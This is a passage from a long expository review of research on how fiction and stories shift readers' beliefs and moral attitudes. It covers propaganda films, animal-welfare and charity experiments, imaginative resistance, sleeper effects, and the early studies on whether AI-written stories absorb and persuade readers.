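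Many audience members may already have shared the film's views, so the violence after screenings does not establish that it changed what they privately thought. Watching a crowd applaud the Klan would have told them that their neighbours agreed with them, and that they could act on their views without being punished. William Simmons refounded the Klan in November 1915, days before the film opened in Atlanta, and used the publicity to recruit. Ang's data cannot separate the effect of new hatred from that of people feeling freer to act on hatred they already had, and both probably contributed.

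Evidence about other propaganda dramas is mostly descriptive. Heinrich Himmler ordered the SS and police to watch the antisemitic film *Jud Süß* in 1940, but no comparison separates the film's effect from that of years of earlier propaganda. The best causal evidence on propaganda before a genocide comes from radio, and concerns talk and music more than drama. The Rwandan station RTLM worked anti-Tutsi jokes and commentary into its programmes and later encouraged the killing. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages that could receive the station with similar villages where hills blocked the signal, and attributed about 10 percent of the violence to its broadcasts.

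Paluck notes that, according to several studies of the genocide, many of the killers acted because leaders, neighbours and the radio had made killing seem acceptable and even necessary, not because of personal prejudice. Ten years later, *New Dawn* also influenced what people saw as acceptable, but in the opposite direction. It made people more willing to contradict an authority but left most of their beliefs about violence unchanged.

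## Stories and judgments of right and wrong

Besides changing a reader's sympathy for a group or her judgment of a single act, a story might change her moral principles, the general standards she applies to many acts. A reader of Samira's story could come to condemn the guard but still hold the principle that a state owes more to its own citizens than to strangers.

### One monkey and animals in general

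In 2014, the Polish crime writer Marek Krajewski added a scene to a forthcoming novel so that researchers could test its effects (Małecki, Pawłowski and Sorokowski, 2016, *Literary Fiction Influences Attitudes Toward Animal Welfare*). In the scene, people exploit and torment a monkey. Krajewski then announced a quiz on Facebook with copies of the novel as prizes, and 1,833 people took part. About half, chosen at random, read the three pages about the monkey. The others read an extract of the same length in which a stranger asks the hero to take on a case. Everyone then answered 53 questions that were supposedly about the personalities and opinions of Krajewski's readers.

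Seven of the questions were about animals, and several of these concerned principles, such as whether human needs should always come before those of animals. On a scale from 7 to 49, the monkey group averaged 33.2 and the control group 31.7. The standard deviation was 6.7, so d was about 0.22, which is typical for a story. Because the questions covered whaling and drug research, the story about one fictional monkey had apparently changed how readers thought about animals in general.

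However, the control group had read nothing about animals, and Małecki and colleagues acknowledge that the scene may simply have made people think about animals. Petterson, Currie and colleagues (2022) investigated this in three preregistered UK experiments, reported in *The effect of narratives on attitudes toward animal welfare*. They compared a translation of Krajewski's scene with a true story about a mistreated monkey, a factual description of a monkey species and texts unrelated to animals. They also asked whether participants would give £1 of their payment to an animal charity.

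| Fiction compared with | People compared | Lead of fiction in concern for animals (d) | Willingness to donate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual description of a monkey | 243 | 0.20 (not significant) | No reliable difference |
| True story about a monkey | 242 | 0.11 (not significant) | No reliable difference |
| Article on dark matter | 243 | 0.35 | Higher with fiction |
| Unrelated nonfiction (second experiment) | 184 | 0.01 (not significant) | Lower with fiction |
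| True story about a monkey or lizard (third experiment) | 290 | 0.37 | No reliable difference |

Petterson and colleagues conclude that any effect may be too small, or too sensitive to details of the design, to measure reliably. That seems fair, but their results contradict the Polish study less than they seem to. None of these comparisons included enough people to reliably detect an effect of 0.2. The two effects measured against unrelated texts (0.35 and 0.01) average about 0.2, which is what Małecki and colleagues found, although the comparison with the dark matter readers was not properly randomized because the researchers recruited them separately. The British participants also started out more concerned about animals than the Polish ones, which left less room for a story to change their attitudes.

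The British experiments leave open whether fiction has more effect than other texts about a suffering animal. Its effect was clearly larger than a true story's in one experiment and barely larger in another.

The amount of suffering in the story may matter too. Małecki and Sorokowski, in *Human Minds and Animal Stories*, found that an account of horse slaughter with the worst details removed had no effect on attitudes in two experiments. A gentle story about a teenager and a horse learning to trust each other also had no effect. They then gave each of 89 students one of three versions of the slaughter account, and the most explicit version had the largest effect. But brutality is apparently not enough, since Petterson and colleagues used the more violent version of the monkey scene in their second experiment, where the lead was 0.01.

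### Stories and arguments for giving to charity

Christopher McVey, then a doctoral student in philosophy, suspected that stories would change moral principles more effectively than the arguments philosophers usually use. He tested this in an experiment on donations, which Schwitzgebel (2022) describes in *Narrative Stories Are More Effective Than Philosophical Arguments*. One group read the true story of Mamtha, a ten-year-old whose family worked as slaves in an Indian sand mine until a charity helped to free them. A second group read an argument adapted from the philosopher Peter Singer, which holds that it is wrong not to prevent something bad when you can do so without giving up anything nearly as important. A third group read both, and a control group read part of a school physics textbook.

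Everyone then learned they had a 10 percent chance of winning $10, and decided how much of it to give to one of six charities if they won. The control group and the argument group pledged about $4 on average. People who read Mamtha's story pledged about $5, and adding the argument to the story made no detectable difference. Attitudes to charitable giving followed the same pattern. The stakes were low, since each extra dollar pledged cost a participant ten cents on average.

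The stories' win is less decisive than it looks because the comparison was uneven. Schwitzgebel says the team read around 200 stories from charities' websites and chose four to use across their experiments. Professional fundraisers had presumably written many of these, whereas the early arguments were not selected this way. The philosopher Matthew Lindauer objected that the argument was much less concrete than the story, and that readers might feel scolded by it. The two texts also describe different problems, slavery in Mamtha's story and poverty in the argument.

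Arguments did better when they were selected through a public contest, which Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman held to find ones that would increase donations. The five finalists drew between $3.32 and $3.98, compared with $2.58 for a control text, according to an article in Nautilus magazine. *Engaging Charitable Giving* (Schwitzgebel, McVey and May, 2022), the published version of the story experiments, reports that all the story conditions and some of the argument conditions raised donations by about $1.

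*Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving* also compares the effectiveness of different arguments. In its larger study, 8,982 people each read one of 90 arguments. The more effective ones mentioned children, described the specific impact of a donation or stressed that a small sum can do a lot of good. Answering objections and pointing out that all people are equal helped less. A good charity story also mentions a child and what a donation did for her, so the difference between stories and arguments may partly be a difference between concrete and abstract writing.

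Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath (2025), in *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving*, still found an advantage for stories. A recipient's testimony raised more money than a Singer-style argument or a set of facts about a cash-transfer programme, although all of them raised more than the control condition. The facts seem to have worked for some reason other than the programme's effectiveness, since people gave about the same whether the figures showed a highly effective programme or one that barely helped anyone.

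Higher donations do not establish that anyone's principles changed. A person can give an extra dollar because she feels sorry for Mamtha and still think that people who keep their money do nothing wrong. Batson's students, who moved Sheri up the waiting list, show that what people do can differ sharply from what they judge to be right. Singer meant his argument to change people's principles. To find out whether Mamtha's story changes them, researchers would need to ask readers whether refusing to donate is wrong.

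### Excusing characters people like

Mamtha's family and the monkey are blameless, but in many stories the character the audience cares about most does things they would condemn in a stranger. Walter White, the chemistry teacher in the television series *Breaking Bad*, makes methamphetamine and kills people, yet many viewers kept hoping for a surprisingly long time that he would get away with it.

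According to affective disposition theory, which Dolf Zillmann and Joanne Cantor developed in the 1970s, audiences continually make moral judgments about what characters do and come to like those whose conduct they approve of. They then hope that things go well for these characters and enjoy the story when they do. The theory explains responses to heroes and villains well, but it predicts that viewers would turn against Walter White in *Breaking Bad* much sooner than they do.

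Arthur Raney proposed in 2004 that viewers often like a character before they judge his conduct, rather than after. They recognise the hero from familiar cues, such as who appears first and whose family they meet, and decide to like him before he has done much. They then interpret his later conduct in ways that protect that liking, telling themselves that he had no choice or that his victims were worse. Psychologists call this *moral disengagement*, which means finding reasons why one's usual standards do not apply.

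Experiments on morally ambiguous characters fit this fairly well. Maja Krakowiak and Mary Beth Oliver (2012) found that people liked such characters less than good ones but found their stories just as absorbing and enjoyable. Krakowiak and Mina Tsay-Vogel (2013) found that readers were more willing to excuse bad behaviour when the character acted for someone else's sake and when the outcome was good. If Samira stole antibiotics from the camp clinic for her son and he recovered, most readers would forgive her. They might be less forgiving if she sold the antibiotics, or if another child died for lack of them.

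It is much less clear whether this leniency carries over to real cases. Erin Kearns and Joseph Young (2018) showed people scenes from *24*, a series whose hero tortures suspects to stop terrorist attacks. Those who saw torture work became more supportive of it in reality. Their judgment of a real practice changed, but liking the hero may have had little to do with it. They may simply have concluded that torture produces reliable information, which is a factual belief. To separate the two explanations, experimenters would have to show the same successful torture carried out by a character viewers like and by one they dislike. Małecki and colleagues similarly suggest that readers might not have become more concerned about animals if a likeable hero had hurt the monkey, whose tormentors were all unpleasant.

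### False facts and false morals

Viewers who excuse Walter White do not usually conclude that making methamphetamine is right. If a narrator told them it was, most would not accept it, even though people readily accept false factual claims from fiction.

David Hume noticed this difference in his 1757 essay "Of the Standard of Taste". Readers of old poetry can easily go along with mistaken beliefs about gods or nature while they read. But to admire conduct they consider vicious, they would have to change the standards by which they judge everything else, which Hume thought both very hard and improper.

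The philosopher Tamar Gendler posed the modern version of the puzzle in 2000. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance*, she asked why people find it comparatively difficult to imagine fictional worlds that they regard as morally deviant. In the stock example, given in PhilPapers' *imaginative resistance*, readers accept an author's statement that Giselda has had her fourth child, but tend to resist the statement that she did the right thing in killing the baby because it was a girl.

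Gendler thinks readers refuse to imagine this because they suspect the author wants them to adopt the view in real life. Other philosophers think readers can't imagine it, because whether a killing is right depends on what happened and why, and an author who has settled those facts can't separately decide whether it was right. Philosophy Talk's *Fiction and Imaginative Resistance* gives the related reason that people judge imagined events with their own moral sense, and have nothing to judge with if an author asks them to set it aside.

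Both explanations can be overstated. According to the blog post *Morality Tales* (2011), readers can accept a strange morality in a story without adopting it in real life, since the morality of fiction and that of real life diverge all the time. For example, a reader can cheer a revenge killing in a Viking saga without thinking any better of revenge afterward.

Jessica Black and Jennifer Barnes have tested how strong the resistance is. In *Impossible or improbable*, people rated how easily they could imagine worlds that were morally deviant, factually unlikely or conceptually contradictory. The morally deviant worlds were harder to imagine than the unlikely ones but easier than the contradictory ones, which counts against the strict claim that people can't imagine them. In *Measuring the unimaginable*, Black and Barnes introduced a questionnaire to measure the tendency to resist. People differed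 a good deal, and Black reports in *Empirically investigating imaginative resistance* that those who were more easily disgusted resisted more. In *Morality and the imagination* (2020), Black and Barnes asked people to carry out a task and not just to imagine something, and people's real moral beliefs still interfered.

These experiments used brief scenarios, so they reveal little about what a novelist can do in 300 pages. They do suggest that an author can change a reader's moral verdict more easily by changing the facts of the story than by challenging the reader's principles. Few readers would accept a story in which it is admirable to leave Samira's sons to freeze because they are foreign, but many more might accept one in which the families at the border carry a deadly plague and the guard, in tears, keeps the gate shut. The guard may then be right by the reader's own standards. *The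 Birth of a Nation* worked similarly. It falsely portrayed Black men as a threat to White women, and audiences who believed this could approve of killing them as a way of protecting people, without believing that murder is good. Imaginative resistance therefore gives readers little protection against a vicious story with well-chosen false facts.

It is also only a weak obstacle to moral improvement. Readers of the monkey scene who already thought that cruelty was wrong only had to notice that this principle applied to more animals than they had considered.

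### Whether readers learn anything

In *Love's Knowledge* (1990), Martha Nussbaum argues that acting well takes this kind of noticing as well as correct principles. A person may need to see, for instance, that a friend's joke is a request for help. Nussbaum calls this moral perception and thinks that attentive reading of novelists such as Henry James trains it.

Gregory Currie, a philosopher and one of the researchers behind the British animal experiments, accepts in *Imagining and Knowing* (2020) that people can learn from fiction but doubts that it is a reliable source. Novelists have no equivalent of the methods scientists use to catch one another's errors. A false picture of human motives may make a better book than a true one, and readers' feeling of having understood something is poor evidence that they have.

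Two invented stories about assisted dying could move readers in opposite directions. Ruth has motor neurone disease and lives in a country where assisted dying is illegal. Her doctor refuses to help her die, and her daughter watches her choke for three days. Harold has the same disease but lives where assisted dying is legal. He applies for it because he believes he is ruining his son's life, and nobody asks him about this belief. After the funeral, his son finds an unopened letter offering Harold a place in a hospice. Suppose both stories are equally absorbing, and Ruth's readers move 0.2 standard deviations towards supporting legalisation while Harold's move the same amount towards opposing it.

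If the question has a right answer, one of these groups has moved away from it. Readers cannot tell from their absorption which group they are in, because both groups were equally absorbed. *Identification as a mechanism of narrative persuasion* (2012) makes such a shift plausible. In that study, 120 people read a story from the viewpoint of one of two characters with opposing goals, and their attitudes shifted to fit that viewpoint. Both versions described the same conflict, so better evidence about the issue cannot explain most of the difference.

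The effect may be smaller for end-of-life decisions than in the example. *Can Brief Narratives Change Readers' Minds About Consequential Choices* (2024) reports an experiment with 824 students in which short stories influenced preferences about medical treatment no more than exposition did. What doctors would choose for themselves had more influence than what other people would choose.

So far, this favours Currie. But two skilful essays could also push people in opposite directions, and nobody concludes from that that arguments teach nothing. An essayist, however, has to state premises, which a reader can check. Whoever wrote Harold's story made the hospice letter arrive too late, and a reader can't tell whether this happens often or almost never. Małecki and colleagues see the same difficulty in their own result, and concede that the plight of one fictional monkey may be too little reason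 to change one's mind about real whales.

Nussbaum has a good reply, which is that we should look for learning in what readers come to understand rather than in their verdicts. Ruth's readers may have understood what it is like to depend on a refusal, and Harold's readers how a free choice can hide a sense of being a burden. Both considerations matter, and someone who has read both stories is better placed to judge than someone who has read one. The University of Kansas' *Study shows testimonials can open acceptance to differing opinions on controversial topics* (2023) describes a related experiment, in which people received either a personal testimonial or an informative article about physician-assisted suicide. Becoming more open to the other side is closer to the learning Nussbaum means than changing sides is.

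Her claim is testable, but not by asking readers whether assisted dying should be legal in general. Researchers could instead give readers three new cases: a patient who has wanted an assisted death for years, one whose children keep mentioning the cost of care, and one whom nobody has told about pain relief. If Harold's story only persuades, its readers will become more opposed in all three cases. If it trains perception, they will object more to the second and third but not to the first, and readers of Ruth's story will still notice the pressure from the children. Even readers who passed this test would need figures to know how common such pressure is where assisted dying is legal.

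## How long the effects last, and the sleeper effect

A reader who warms to refugees after finishing Samira's story may have forgotten both the story and the feeling a month later. More than half of the studies that Rahmani and colleagues reviewed could not have detected this, because outcomes were measured only once, immediately after the story ended. Researchers who measure again later usually find that the effect has shrunk, but a few have reported that it grew. If effects often grow, a story that looks harmless when tested immediately could still change people's minds weeks later.

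### Decay, persistence and growth

An effect persists if some of it remains after a delay, and it decays if it gets smaller in the meantime, so a single effect can do both. An absolute sleeper effect is persuasion that grows after exposure. Measuring it takes a control group at both times, because people's opinions of refugees also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the story. The effect after the delay must be larger than the effect at once:

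$$\text{Story}_{\text{later}} - \text{Control}_{\text{later}} \;>\; \text{Story}_{\text{at once}} - \text{Control}_{\text{at once}}$$

In the invented example below, people rate refugees from 0 to 100 either right after reading or two weeks later. The last two columns show what might happen if those two weeks are uneventful and if a ferry full of refugees sinks during them.

| | At once | Two weeks later, quiet news | Two weeks later, ferry disaster |
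|---|---|---|---|
| Samira's story | 55 | 58 | 60 |
| Unrelated story | 50 | 50 | 57 |
| Effect of Samira's story | 5 | 8 | 3 |

In the quiet fortnight, the effect grows from 5 points to 8, an absolute sleeper effect. After the ferry disaster, the readers of Samira's story give even higher ratings, but the control group's ratings rise more, so the story's effect shrinks to 3 points. A researcher who tested the control group only once would mistake this decay for a sleeper effect.

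The inequality can also hold when a story has persuaded nobody. Suppose readers find Samira's story manipulative and at first rate refugees at 46, 4 points below the control group. Two weeks later, both groups are at 50. The difference has risen from −4 to 0, but only because the readers' irritation has passed. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, therefore count growth as a sleeper effect only if the audience initially agrees with the message at least as much as the control group does.

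A relative sleeper effect is a weaker result, in which both effects may fade but one message's effect fades more slowly than that of a comparison message, usually the same message from a more trustworthy source.

Growth in an effect is hard to detect because it is the difference between two differences, each with its own margin of error. If each delay is tested on separate groups, an experiment needs about 785 people in each of four groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting growth of 0.2 standard deviations. That is twice as many per group as it would need to detect a single difference of that size between two groups.

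### Forgetting who said it

The idea of the sleeper effect comes from research on the *Why We Fight* films, which the US Army showed to soldiers during the Second World War. Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield compared the opinions of soldiers who had seen one of the films with those of soldiers who had not, either five days or nine weeks after the screening. The difference was larger after nine weeks. They suggested that soldiers might at first discount what they heard because they distrusted its source, and then forget the source sooner than the content. Psychologists use the term "discounting cue" for information that gives people a reason to distrust a message.

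Hovland and Walter Weiss tested the idea in 1951 by attributing the same texts to trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. The trustworthy sources were more persuasive at first, but their influence later faded, while that of the untrustworthy sources stayed the same or rose slightly. People could still name the untrustworthy sources when asked, so Hovland and Weiss proposed that people remember both the content and its source but stop connecting the two. Someone asked about border guards might immediately think of a family turned away in the cold, and remember only on reflection that she read about them in a novel.

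Many later researchers failed to find an absolute sleeper effect. In 1974, Paulette Gillig and Anthony Greenwald reported seven unsuccessful tests with 656 people and asked in their title whether it was time to lay the effect to rest. Four years later, Charles Gruder and colleagues pointed out that a fair test needs a message that is persuasive on its own and a cue that completely cancels its effect. People must then stop connecting the cue with the message before the message loses its own influence. Gruder's team found sleeper effects only when these conditions held.

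Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, looked for a reliable way to produce the sleeper effect. In 16 computerised experiments, 478 people read short messages about consumer products or public policies, then gave their opinions either immediately or after up to about 20 further screens. Only 5 of the 26 tests found a significant sleeper effect, and in 4 of those 5 the discounting cue came after the message. A final experiment repeated one of Gruder's experiments over six weeks, using the original long message. The message became more persuasive over time when a disclaimer followed it, but not when the disclaimer came first.

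Pratkanis and colleagues concluded that the message and the cue act like two opposing messages whose effects decay at different rates. Suppose Samira's story, presented as true, raises ratings of refugees by 10 points, and a note at the end revealing that a charity made her up lowers them by 10. The immediate net effect is zero. If a month later the story still raises ratings by 6 points and the note lowers them by only 1, readers will be 5 points above the control group. Ratings rise over the month even though the story's own effect shrinks, because the note's effect shrinks faster. If readers see the note first, they may doubt each scene as they read it, so the story never raises their ratings by the full 10 points.

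Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 data sets from 24 reports. Among people who received a discounting cue, persuasion grew by an average of 0.08 to 0.09 standard deviations, and the confidence interval only just excluded zero. It grew more when both the message and the cue had a strong initial impact, when the cue came last, and when people were able or motivated to think about the message. Gruder's first experiment illustrates the first condition. Persuasion later grew by 0.44 for a message about the four-day working week, whose effect a disclaimer had initially eliminated. It did not grow for a message about a traffic rule, which had moved opinions by 0.33 despite the disclaimer.

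Most of these messages were arguments, and stories do not fit the conditions very well. Readers usually learn from a novel's cover that it is fiction, so the cue comes before the text, where it is less effective. A label naming an AI as the author could come before or after the text. Persuasion also grew most in people who were thinking about the arguments, and absorbed readers supposedly do this less.

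### False facts in a kidnapping story

Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, nevertheless expected fiction to produce an absolute sleeper effect. They thought that absorbed readers form vivid, lasting memories of what they read but take little note of where it came from. Under the standard models of persuasion, the effect should instead soon fade, because readers rarely scrutinise a fact that a character mentions in passing, and opinions formed without much thought tend not to last.

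The experiment used a German version of "The Kidnapping", a 19-page story about a student whose family and friends stage his abduction. The characters discuss 16 factual topics. The story had two versions, each with eight true claims and eight false ones, such as that seat belts do not help in a crash or that exercise is bad for the heart. Each topic had a true claim in one version and a false claim in the other. Of the 81 participants in Cologne, 58 read one of these versions and 23 read an unrelated story of the same length. About half answered questions about the 16 topics immediately, and the rest about two weeks later. They rated how much they agreed with a statement and how certain they were, both on 9-point scales.

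The table shows how much readers of "The Kidnapping" differed from the control group. A negative number for agreement means the readers were less inclined to accept the truth.

| | At once | After two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the truth, after false claims | −0.34 | −0.61 |
| Agreement with the truth, after true claims | 0.00 | +0.15 |
| Certainty, after false claims | −0.21 | −0.05 |
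| Certainty, after true claims | +0.38 | +0.12 |

Appel and Richter found that a story's false claims had nearly twice as much effect after two weeks as they did immediately. Right after the story, readers were less certain about topics on which it had misinformed them than about the other topics. Two weeks later, their certainty on both kinds of topic was close to the control group's. If this is right, the false beliefs had become stronger and no longer felt doubtful. Appel and Richter take this as a sign that readers had absorbed the claims into their general knowledge.

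Two strengths of the design are that all 81 people came back for the second session and that nobody answered the questions twice, so no one could repeat an earlier answer. But with only about 29 story readers at each delay, the evidence that the effect grew is weak. The gap between true and false claims widened significantly, from 0.34 to 0.76 (p < .05). More than a third of that widening came from the true claims, which readers endorsed more strongly after two weeks. The effect of the false claims grew by 0.27, only about one and a half times its standard error, so this growth alone could easily be due to chance. The evidence that readers' certainty returned to normal is weaker still, because the change over time was not significant (p = .32).

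Another problem is that Appel and Richter subtracted the control group's average from each story reader's score without stating whether that average came only from control participants tested at the same time as the reader. If it did, each average came from only about a dozen people. If they used one average for both delays, the experiment did not control for changes over the two weeks.

They also did not test whether readers had separated the claims from their source. They suggest a good test, which is to remind some readers, just before the delayed questions, that the claims came from a story. If the sleeper effect depends on losing track of the source, the reminder should remove the effect.

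A second experiment, by Jakob Jensen and colleagues, also found that a story's effect grew over time. According to the Boston Globe's *TV's Sleeper Effect* (2011), students watched an episode of the legal drama *Boston Legal* in which a child dies of an allergic reaction even though a teacher uses an EpiPen, an adrenaline injector that is actually very reliable. The students doubted EpiPens more two weeks later than they did immediately after the episode. This supports Appel and Richter's result with a different story in a different medium.

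Both experiments are about facts, however, and neither shows that moral attitudes grow stronger in the same way. *Our House of Cards*, a paper that urges political scientists to take fiction seriously, cites both as evidence of sleeper effects but notes that little research on fiction has dealt with political beliefs.

There is some reason to expect moral attitudes to strengthen less over time. Readers who know a story is invented have good reason to doubt what a character says about seat belts, since the author may have made it up. They have much less reason to doubt that turning away a freezing family is wrong, because that judgment does not depend on whether the family exists. If knowing that the story was fiction never weakened its effect on a moral attitude, forgetting that it was fiction would not strengthen the effect. The exception would be a moral attitude that rests on a factual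 claim, such as how often guards turn families away.

### What usually happens over time

In experiments that compared film, television or audio stories with no message or a placebo, Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.268 standard deviations immediately after the story (95% interval 0.168 to 0.368). When researchers waited more than a day, with delays ranging from a week to two years, the average was 0.199 (0.033 to 0.364). The difference could be due to chance, which might suggest that stories lose little of their influence over time.

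But the two averages come largely from different studies. Online experimenters, for example, almost never measure outcomes after a delay, so field experiments make up a larger share of the delayed results. Field experiments tend to find smaller effects at any time, which could make effects look as if they had decayed. Because follow-ups are expensive, researchers may also run them mostly when they expect a strong effect, which would hide decay.

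Studies that measure the same audience twice avoid this problem, since the story, setting and people stay the same. Rahmani and colleagues report that the effect declined in almost all of these studies, although in some it lasted more than a year. But some people drop out before the second survey, and those who stay may repeat their first answers to be consistent, which would make any change look smaller than it was.

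Sleeper effect theory helps explain why decline is so common. Persuasion grows over time when something has held it back at first, but most of these stories had a clear effect straight away. Little of their influence was left to emerge later, so the effect gradually shrinks as people forget the story and hear other things about the subject.

Studies of prejudice fit this pattern. The effects of *Little Mosque on the Prairie* and *The Birth of a Nation* on viewers' attitudes had shrunk by the later follow-ups, but much of each effect seems to have remained.

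The Ugandan videos about violence against women are a possible exception. Their effect on women's willingness to tell the women's representative about a beating roughly doubled between the two-month and eight-month surveys. The increase may be due to chance, and nothing suggests that the women had distrusted the videos and then forgotten why. If the increase was real, a more likely explanation is that the villagers kept talking about the videos, or saw that neighbours who spoke up were not scolded for it.

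### Why a lasting advantage is not a sleeper effect

Oschatz and Marker examined whether the small advantage of stories over arguments and other non-narrative messages lasts. In their 14 studies, the advantage was 0.14 standard deviations immediately and 0.16 after delays of one day to six months. The difference was not significant (p = .119).

It would be easy to read these figures as evidence that stories keep their full influence, or even gain some. They don't show either, because both are differences between two messages. The hypothetical refugee experiment, in which the leaflet gives the same facts without a story, shows why:

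| Average rating of refugees | At once | Two months later |
|---|---|---|
| Samira's story | 56 | 53 |
| Leaflet | 54 | 51 |
| No message | 50 | 50 |

The story's effect is 2 points larger than the leaflet's both times, even though it halves from 6 points to 3. The gap would also stay the same if neither effect changed or if both grew by the same amount. Oschatz and Marker think both effects fade together as newer messages crowd them out. That is plausible, but their analysis couldn't confirm it because it didn't include a group that received no message.

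They had also considered that the effects of stories might fade faster, because people think less carefully about the information in them, or more slowly, because people go on thinking about the characters. The steady average supports neither possibility.

The advantage may be less steady than the averages suggest, though. When Oschatz and Marker compared longer and shorter delays, it fell by about 0.002 standard deviations for each additional day (p = .037). They describe this as close to zero, but over two months it adds up to 0.12, most of the average advantage. If the decline continued at that rate, stories would have no advantage after roughly five months. The estimate comes from few studies, and those with longer delays may differ in other ways, so it only justifies caution about claims that the advantage lasts.

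The results also vary by outcome. After the delay, the advantage was 0.19 for attitudes and 0.13 for intentions, close to the immediate figures. For behaviour, which researchers measured only after a delay, it was 0.15. For beliefs it had risen from almost nothing to 0.11, but with an interval from −0.11 to 0.34. In the seven studies that used fiction, the advantage barely changed, from 0.07 immediately to 0.08 after the delay. If stories generally produced sleeper effects, fiction should be especially likely to show them, because knowing that a story is invented is itself a discounting cue.

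### Remembering stories and statistics

Stories can have a more lasting influence than statistics because people remember them better. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), the economists Thomas Graeber, Christopher Roth and Florian Zimmermann told people about several hypothetical products and asked them to estimate how good each one's reviews were, both immediately and a day later. For some products, people learned how many of the reviews were positive, and for others they read a single review describing one customer's experience. After a day, the effect of a statistic on people's estimates had faded by 73 percent on average, compared with 32 percent for a story.

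If a statistic and a story each moved someone's estimate by 20 points at first, about 5 points of the statistic's effect and 14 of the story's would remain the next day. Even a story that started with half the statistic's effect would be slightly ahead by then. A test straight after reading can therefore favour the message that has less effect a day later. The stories' slower fading is a relative sleeper effect in the broad sense, but not an absolute one, because they lost influence too.

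Graeber and colleagues attribute the difference to how people search their memory. A question brings to mind whatever resembles it, and similar information makes the right memory harder to retrieve. A question about border guards resembles the scene in which a guard stops Samira, and probably little else the reader has come across. But the percentage of refugees who find work is one of many percentages about refugees, so the reader can easily confuse it with the others or fail to recall it.

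This result seems to conflict with the steady advantage that Oschatz and Marker found. The people in the memory experiment learned about several similar products in one session, which makes figures especially easy to mix up, and they had to recall the information to answer well. But someone can still favour cancer screening after forgetting every reason for it. Better memory for stories may therefore matter more for factual estimates than for attitudes. The meta-analysis also differs from the experiment in that most of its studies were about health, with delays much longer than a day.

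### Stories that readers know to be false

In the usual account of the sleeper effect, a reason to distrust a message reduces its influence at first, but does so less over time. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) found in *Learning From False Stories* that such a reason may not fully remove the influence even at first. They asked 1,500 people to guess what percentage of analysts had rated a hypothetical company positively. Without further information, the best guess was 50. Participants then saw one analyst's verdict, either alone or with a short paragraph explaining it, and made a first guess. Next, they learned whether the verdict was about this company or a different one. If it was about a different one, they should have gone back to 50.

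On average, people who had seen only the verdict ended up 1.3 points away from 50 in the direction of the verdict, and those who had also read the explanation ended up 4.2 points away. The gap was about as large when participants in another experiment knew before reading anything that the information was irrelevant, so they had apparently not overlooked or misunderstood the correction.

Musolff and colleagues explain this by the other examples a story brings to mind. A glowing account of a company's leaders reminds people of other successful companies, which shifts their sense of what a typical company is like. When they learn that the account is irrelevant, they can discard the analyst's verdict, but they don't know how to undo the shift. Tone of voice supports this. When people described a company aloud after learning that what they had heard about it was irrelevant, their tone still matched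 the discredited information, about twice as strongly if they had heard an explanation as if they had heard only a verdict.

The explanation also predicts that dull, factual paragraphs will have a smaller lasting effect. Such paragraphs added 0.9 points to the effect of the verdict, which was not significant, while evaluative paragraphs in the same written format added 2.4 points. The difference between 0.9 and 2.4 could itself be due to chance, so the researchers' conclusion that neutral wording eliminates the effect is too strong.

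Some people were unaware of the story's influence. Guesses by those who denied using the irrelevant story were still about 1 point off. Most of the effect came from people who admitted that the story had influenced them but did not fully correct for it. People were also slightly more confident in their guesses after a false story than after a false verdict alone, although their guesses after the story were worse.

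Unlike Samira's story, these "stories" praise or criticise a company in general terms, with no plot and hardly any events, so they are closer to vivid opinions than to narratives. The guesses are about facts, and an error of 4 points is small. Readers who spend hours with a character before learning that the author lied about the events might find it harder to return to their earlier views, but this is speculation.

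Musolff and colleagues measured beliefs within a single session, so they could not tell whether the influence of the false stories later grew or faded. A correction that only partly worked could still become less effective over time. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, a paper on warnings about fake news, raises this possibility for articles tagged as "disputed". If someone later sees the same article without the tag, perhaps because a friend sent it, they may remember the claim but not the warning.

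## Whether AI-written stories absorb and persuade readers

Learning that an AI wrote a story could also put readers off it, even if it is good, while a dull story will bore them whoever they think wrote it. A study can easily confuse the effect of an AI story's quality with the effect of believing that an AI wrote it.

### Separating the text from the label

Suppose a charity asks both a novelist and a language model to write Samira's story. Researchers give each reader one of the two texts and a source label, choosing both at random, so half of the labels are false. Readers then rate refugees from 0 to 100. The average ratings might be:

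| | Label: written by a person | Label: written by an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Novelist's text | 56 | 53 |
| AI's text | 57 | 54 |

The AI's text scores 1 point higher than the novelist's under either label, and the AI label lowers either text's score by 3 points. The most persuasive combination is therefore the AI's text falsely labeled as the novelist's. A researcher who used only true labels would compare 56 for the novelist's text with 54 for the AI's, and might conclude that the novelist had written the more persuasive story.

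In this example, the label has the same negative effect on both texts. It could hurt the AI's text more, for instance if it made readers notice clumsy sentences they would otherwise have skimmed over. Only an experiment with all four combinations of text and label can show this, and several of the best-known studies test just two. Some researchers vary the label on a single text, and others compare texts without mentioning AI.

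### How AI texts compare with human ones

In three preregistered experiments, Chu and Liu (2024, *Can AI tell good stories?*) varied whether a story was written by a human or GPT-4 and whether it was labeled as human-written or AI-written. The human stories came from earlier social science research and interventions, and ChatGPT wrote its own versions from the published descriptions. The AI stories were often as persuasive as the human ones and generally provoked less counterarguing.

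The results for absorption are less clear. According to the paper's abstract, the AI stories often matched the human ones. But in an article for Down To Earth, the researchers write that the more than 2,000 participants generally found the human stories more transporting, regardless of how the stories were labeled. Perhaps the AI stories were slightly less absorbing, but not reliably in every experiment.

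If so, the result fits poorly with the idea that absorption persuades by suppressing objections, since less absorbing stories should then provoke more objections. But GPT-4's stories may have contained little to object to. In the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024), Chu describes AI as good at writing consistent, logical text. The human stories were also a fairly low standard for comparison, because researchers usually write such materials to test a hypothesis, not to match the quality of novels.

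Appel, Małecki and colleagues (2025), in *I, ChatGPT*, used far more stories. They asked 100 German students to each write a story on a different topic, such as a creative saleswoman, and to make it as entertaining as possible. The students had 50 minutes, a limit of 400 words and no internet connection. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, wrote a story on each of the same topics. The researchers then had 380 people each read one of the 200 stories, chosen at random, and did not mention AI until the end.

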